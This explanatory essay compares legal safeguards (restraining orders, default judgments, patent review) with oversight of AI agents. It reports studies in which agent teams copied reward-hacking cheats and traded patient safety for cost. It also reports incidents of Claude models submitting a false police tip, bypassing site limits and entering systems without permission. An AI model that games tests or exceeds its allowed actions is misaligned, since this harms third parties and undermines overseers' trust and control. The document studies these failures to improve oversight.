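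### Giving one agent responsibility for the result

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of organising oversight within a team of AI agents. In one task, agents built a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets, since catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

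A single agent usually gave safety more weight than a team did. The team had a manager that split up the work and eight coders that each wrote one part. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

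Mutual critique did not close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues separately tested assigning each coder a reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. They then repeated all three tests with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. A shared group chat helped somewhat with two of the models but was unreliable overall.

Naming one coder as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any coder's files. This was effective on three of the five models and had mixed results on the other two. The most reliable arrangement was to appoint a safety lead and also have the manager write down safety requirements before dividing up the work.

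The likely cause of the gap is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Across the models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than the basic team. The difference fell to 4 points and was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The same three behaviours explained about three quarters of the safety lead's benefit but almost none of the benefit from the document, which seems to have worked by making each coder more cautious.

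This analysis depends on another Claude model's reading of the transcripts. That model had access to each run's outcome, which might have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. In a second task, a news recommender, diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap instead of the largest. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

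The safety lead isn't an opponent in the usual sense, because it repairs the work instead of arguing against it before a judge. But the comparison suggests that the reviewers failed because each was responsible for approving a piece of work, while the danger came from how the finished program treated patients. An amicus limited to the issues a court identifies has a similar problem. A developer who appoints a critic should probably make it responsible for the whole result and give it the power to act on what it finds. A critic with that much power also needs a check, since an error by the safety lead can affect every file.

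### When catching a cheat isn't enough

An opponent can get a bad output rejected and still fail to protect the team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code specifically to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the problem.

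Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. The record labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat gave only limited protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer read the submissions and approved 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labelled as rejected, 59 (34%) cheated themselves, about five times the rate for agents working alone.

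Vaid suggests that an accepted label in the record implies permission, while the code demonstrates a method. Rejection removes the implied permission but leaves the code as an example, and in these problems a cheat was the only example of code that passed every test. A court's reasons for rejecting a dishonest claim can likewise teach others how to make one, but people reading a judgment usually have more to fear from being caught than Vaid's agents, who faced no penalty. Removing rejected work from the shared record might help, though Vaid didn't test this.

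Warnings from honest teammates worked better when they came early. In teams with one cheater whose work had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning in the team chat, and 2 cheated after two. Once the cheat was labeled as accepted in the record, 82% still cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. A note from an honest agent made almost no difference when it was in the record instead of the chat.

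These chats helped more reliably than the ones in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, probably because Vaid arranged for someone to give a warning. The warning named the faulty test and the rule against cheating. Srinivasan and colleagues' agents had a place to object, but they had to notice the problem and speak up on their own.

Most of Vaid's experiments used a single model, and in most of them he planted the first cheat himself. The effect also appeared in every other OpenAI model he tested and in two open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That result may not hold in other settings, as Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

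For a developer running a team of agents, the timing of an objection may matter as much as its quality. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. Correcting the record later helped only partly. When he added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%.

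## Provisional acceptance and later challenge

Even a late objection can be useful if the decision hasn't yet done much harm. Courts therefore limit what an order can do, and how long it lasts, when they have heard only one side and the other hasn't yet had a chance to contest it. People could treat AI outputs the same way, using them before anyone has challenged them as long as someone could later get a bad one reversed.

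### Orders that expire by themselves

A temporary restraining order bars someone from doing something, such as demolishing a building, until a court can hold a proper hearing. In US federal courts, these orders are governed by Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*. A judge can issue one without notifying the other side only if sworn facts clearly show that the applicant would suffer immediate and irreparable harm before the other side could respond. The applicant's lawyer must also explain in writing why the court shouldn't require notice.

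The order must state what the harm is, why it is irreparable and why the judge didn't wait for the other side. It lasts at most 14 days. The judge can extend it for the same period for a good reason, but any longer extension needs the restrained party's consent. The court must hold a hearing as early as possible, and must dissolve the order if the applicant doesn't pursue the case there. The restrained party can ask the court to lift the order sooner, on two days' notice.

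The time limit may be the most useful of these safeguards, because it works even if nobody objects. Suppose a wrong decision does harm every day for a year unless the person affected contests it, which gets it reversed in 14 days. If 90% of people contest such decisions, the harm lasts 49 days on average. If only 10% do, the average is 330 days, and halving the time to reversal shortens it by less than a day. If the decision lapses automatically after 14 days, the harm never lasts longer than that.

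Expiry also ends sound decisions, so somebody has to renew them, and renewals can become routine. Expiry suits some AI actions better than others. An agent's block on a suspicious account can lapse after two weeks, but a company can't sensibly let every merged code change lapse.

Rule 65 also requires applicants other than the US government to give security, usually a bond, to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrongful. Suppose an order is worth $10,000 to the applicant and costs the other side $40,000. Without security, the applicant gains from requesting the order even if it expects to lose later. If the applicant must pay the full $40,000 for a wrongful order, the request is worthwhile only when the chance of the order being wrongful is below 25%. American courts generally limit compensation to the amount of the bond, so a $20,000 bond would raise the threshold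 to 50%.

### Judgments against people who never appear

Rule 65 works best when the restrained party wants to fight back and has a lawyer. In the United States, people sued by companies over unpaid debts usually don't respond. The court then enters a default judgment, and the company wins without a trial. That judgment typically stays in force for years, so failing to respond leads to a lasting decision.

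Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020) reports that fewer than 10% of defendants had lawyers, compared with nearly all plaintiffs. Where data existed, more than 70% of cases ended in default judgments. Pew's *To Reform Debt Collection Litigation, Courts Need Better Data* (2022) puts the share at up to 82%. Creditors with a judgment can take part of a defendant's wages or empty their bank account. Debt Collection Lab's *One-Sided Litigation* finds that consumers took part in fewer than 10% of 2.2 million Californian cases.

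These figures don't measure how many judgments were wrong. Many defendants presumably owe the money and see no point in going to court, but the courts did little to check. According to Law360's *Is Now The Time To Reform How Courts Handle Debt Cases?*, Pew found that only 11 states required documented proof of a debt when the consumer was absent. Debt buyers, which purchase old debts at a deep discount, often don't have the documents. The Center for Responsible Lending (2020), a consumer advocacy group, says debt buyers frequently win judgments, even against people who don't owe anything.

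The Federal Trade Commission reported similar problems in *The Structure and Practices of the Debt Buying Industry* (2013). Buyers received no documents at the time of purchase for most debt portfolios, and they said they verified only about half of the debts that consumers disputed.

Courts often accepted a signed affidavit in place of documents. In 2015, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered two of the largest debt buyers, Encore Capital Group and Portfolio Recovery Associates, to refund up to $61 million after finding that they had used affidavits in which employees falsely claimed knowledge of the debts. The bureau also sued a Georgia law firm, Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, alleging that one of its lawyers had signed over 130,000 debt lawsuits in two years. That is about 260 per working day, or less than two minutes each, compared with the three minutes Utah judges typically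 spent reviewing a warrant. The firm later settled.

Even the proof that a defendant received the court papers can be false, because it is usually just a sworn statement by whoever was supposed to deliver them. In 2009, New York's attorney general asked a court to throw out about 100,000 default judgments, alleging that a delivery company had lied about serving people.

Defendants who do receive the papers may not recognise the company that is suing them. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) reports that in 2025 the debt buyer LVNV Funding filed 23% of all debt cases in the four states with data. It filed nearly five times as many cases that year as in 2019.

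Debt Collection Lab's *How State Policies Affect Court Judgments in Debt Collection Lawsuits* finds that defendants with lawyers were 91.1% less likely to receive a default judgment. Lawyers may help, but this figure overstates their effect. Courts mostly enter default judgments against people who don't respond, and someone who has hired a lawyer has usually decided to respond. Giving a lawyer to everyone who currently ignores the court papers would probably have a smaller effect.

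Some recent reforms require the plaintiff to support a claim, or have the court check it, without waiting for the defendant to challenge it. In 2026, Virginia and Washington passed laws requiring debt collectors to file evidence such as a recent statement or a record of who has owned the debt. The Los Angeles Superior Court is testing AI to help people check such documents. Stanford Law School's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) reports preliminary results in which people made 53% fewer errors and took 33% less time with AI than without it.

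### Why patent offices don't look harder

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually for up to 20 years from the application. The examiner who decides whether to grant it normally hears only from the applicant. In *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001), the legal scholar Mark Lemley estimated that American examiners spent about 18 hours on each application. He defended such short examinations because only about 2% of patents ever led to a lawsuit, and far fewer to a trial. Most of the extra work of examining applications more thoroughly would go into patents that their owners never used against anyone.

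Suppose 20 out of 1,000 patents end up in court. Spending another $5,000 on examining every patent would cost $5 million, while a $100,000 inquiry into each of the 20 would cost $2 million. The early examination becomes cheaper if each later inquiry costs more than $250,000, as American patent trials easily can. But early examination would prevent only some of those trials, so Lemley's argument may still hold.

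The argument carries over to AI outputs that nobody relies on, such as a draft the user throws away. It is weaker for code. A patent owner who wants money from a competitor has to contact that competitor, who then knows about the patent and has a reason to challenge it, but a security hole can do damage for years without anyone hearing about it.

Later review also has to be good enough to catch what the first review missed. American courts presume that a patent is valid and require clear and convincing evidence to invalidate it, even though the original examination takes only 18 hours. A developer who accepts AI outputs provisionally shouldn't treat the first acceptance as evidence that an output is sound, unless someone checked it.

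The results of later challenges are a poor guide to how many bad decisions got through. *Empirical Evidence on the Validity of Litigated Patents* (Allison and Lemley, 1998) found that courts had invalidated 46% of about 300 patents whose validity they finally decided. But these patents were not typical, because owners sue over valuable ones and the two sides tend to settle when the result looks obvious. The remaining cases are mostly close, which pushes the rate towards half whatever the quality of patents in general. For the same reason, the share of complaints about an AI system that turn out to be justified is a poor estimate of its error rate.

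In 2011, Congress created a cheaper way to challenge patents, called inter partes review, in which administrative judges at the Patent Office reconsider a patent with both sides present. In 2025, the office began refusing to review many older patents, often those more than about six years old, because their owners had developed "settled expectations". That October, its director took over deciding whether to begin each review. The office also proposed rules that would make challengers give up similar arguments in court and would bar many reviews of patents that had survived an earlier challenge. A challenger generally can't appeal a refusal.

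Patent owners reasonably object to repeated challenges, and investors want to know which patents they can rely on. But a deadline that starts when the office grants a patent can pass before a company has any reason to challenge it, because the company may first learn of a ten-year-old patent when its owner sues. The company can still defend itself in court, at greater expense. If the court invalidates the patent, competitors can use the invention too, so each has a reason to let another pay for the challenge, much like the blockchain checkers who hope that others are checking.

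### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

The debt and patent cases suggest that later review works only if someone affected knows about the decision, can contest it and has enough reason to. An incident in the summer of 2026 shows what can happen when only the first condition is missing.

On July 18, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The tip suggested that its sender had seen someone matching a description near the scene. The model's instructions prohibited several kinds of action, including purchases and destructive submissions, but not submitting forms.

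Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police nine days after that, on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators, but the police didn't explain why. Neither the company nor the police had noticed the mistake by then, so it was largely luck that no detective spent time on the tip or questioned anyone because of it.

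The police had good reason to reject a false tip and could easily have done so, but the form looked like a message from a member of the public. A 14-day period for the police to object would have ended 58 days before anyone at Anthropic knew there was something to object to.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes this and other cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms, exploited a software flaw or worked around limits on access. Some cases involved federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". It notified each agency involved and briefed the White House. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations,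 and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that it began changing its training.

Cutting off web access prevents similar accidents in those evaluations, but it can't help with agents that need the web. A legal deadline for giving notice would help only partly. European data protection law, for example, generally gives an organisation 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to report it to the regulator. A similar rule for false tips would have cut the nine days to three and left the 72 days unchanged.

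### Making a later challenge possible

An agent could give notice by identifying itself in every form and message it sends, with a contact address and a reference number. The police could then have recognised the tip as AI-written and traced it with one email. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* already provides an address for reporting safety issues with its models, but Anthropic asks for enough detail to replicate the problem. A police officer with a strange tip can't provide that detail, as a security researcher often can, but a reference number would let the company find the record.

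Retained logs let a developer find mistakes that nobody reported. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of transcripts that the company came across in August, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

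Without those logs, the January incident might never have been discovered, and even with them discovery took about seven months. Searching a sample of each day's logs would probably be more useful than one enormous search after something has gone wrong. Logs of ordinary use are harder to keep than logs of tests because they contain users' private information, and a longer record means more can leak.

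Staged release limits how many people a flaw can affect before anyone notices it. OpenAI and Anthropic have been releasing some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). If the partners use a model 100,000 times, a flaw that appears once in 10,000 uses will turn up about ten times, but one that appears once in 10 million uses has a 1% chance of turning up. Partners are also more likely to report problems that hurt them than problems that hurt other people.

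Developers can make many actions easier to reverse. An agent can move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them, or schedule a payment for the next morning. The delay is useful only if someone who might object hears about the payment before it goes out. A reversible action may not stay reversible for long. A merged code change is easy to undo on the first day but much harder after 50 more changes depend on it, just as businesses come to depend on a patent as it ages.

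A developer also has to choose what happens if nobody responds. For low-stakes, reversible actions, the agent can reasonably go ahead. If an agent proposes to close a customer's account, silence could mean that the customer never saw the message, so it would be safer to keep the account open until a person has looked at the case. Otherwise the customer could lose the account by default, much like a defendant in a debt case who never saw the notice.

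Compensation gives people a reason to complain and companies a reason to be careful. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline refused to pay, and in 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to give him about 800 Canadian dollars. Moffatt knew about the mistake because it had cost him money. He also had a screenshot as evidence and access to an inexpensive tribunal. Few people harmed by AI errors have all these advantages. For example, a job applicant whom an AI system wrongly ranks below others may never learn why they were passed over.

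The closest equivalent to a bond would be money the company sets aside, or insurance it buys, before it deploys an agent. This would matter most when the company is small and the agent could do a lot of damage, because the company might otherwise be unable to pay a successful claim. Insurance would also give insurers a reason to check the agent.

### Harm that nobody can reverse

Under Rule 65, a court can issue a temporary restraining order before the other side responds if waiting would cause irreparable harm, but these orders usually stop someone from acting. A similar distinction between stopping an action and taking one makes sense for AI agents. An agent that suspects fraud could hold a payment without first hearing from the customer, but it should have stronger grounds before sending a payment that the bank can't recover. A pause can also do permanent harm, for example if it delays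 a patient's medicine.

Irreversible actions can account for most of the risk even when they are rare. Suppose 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, and flaws are equally common in reversible and irreversible actions but do 500 times as much harm in irreversible ones. A later review that prevented 90% of the harm from reversible actions would prevent only 18% of the total harm.

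A developer could require a challenge before each irreversible action, but an agent may not recognise which actions are irreversible. Anthropic's instructions in the Philadelphia case prohibited destructive submissions, but submitting a form on a public website may not have looked destructive to the agent.

Leaked information is especially hard to deal with afterwards. A company can delete the file, but it can't find every copy or make people forget what they read. Telling those affected quickly can still limit the damage in some cases. The owner of a leaked password can change it, and a bank can replace a card number. But nobody can replace a medical history, and someone hiding from a violent former partner may have to move house if an agent reveals their address. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, creates the same problem. A developer can withdraw a model that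 runs on its own computers, but other people will keep their copies of published weights.
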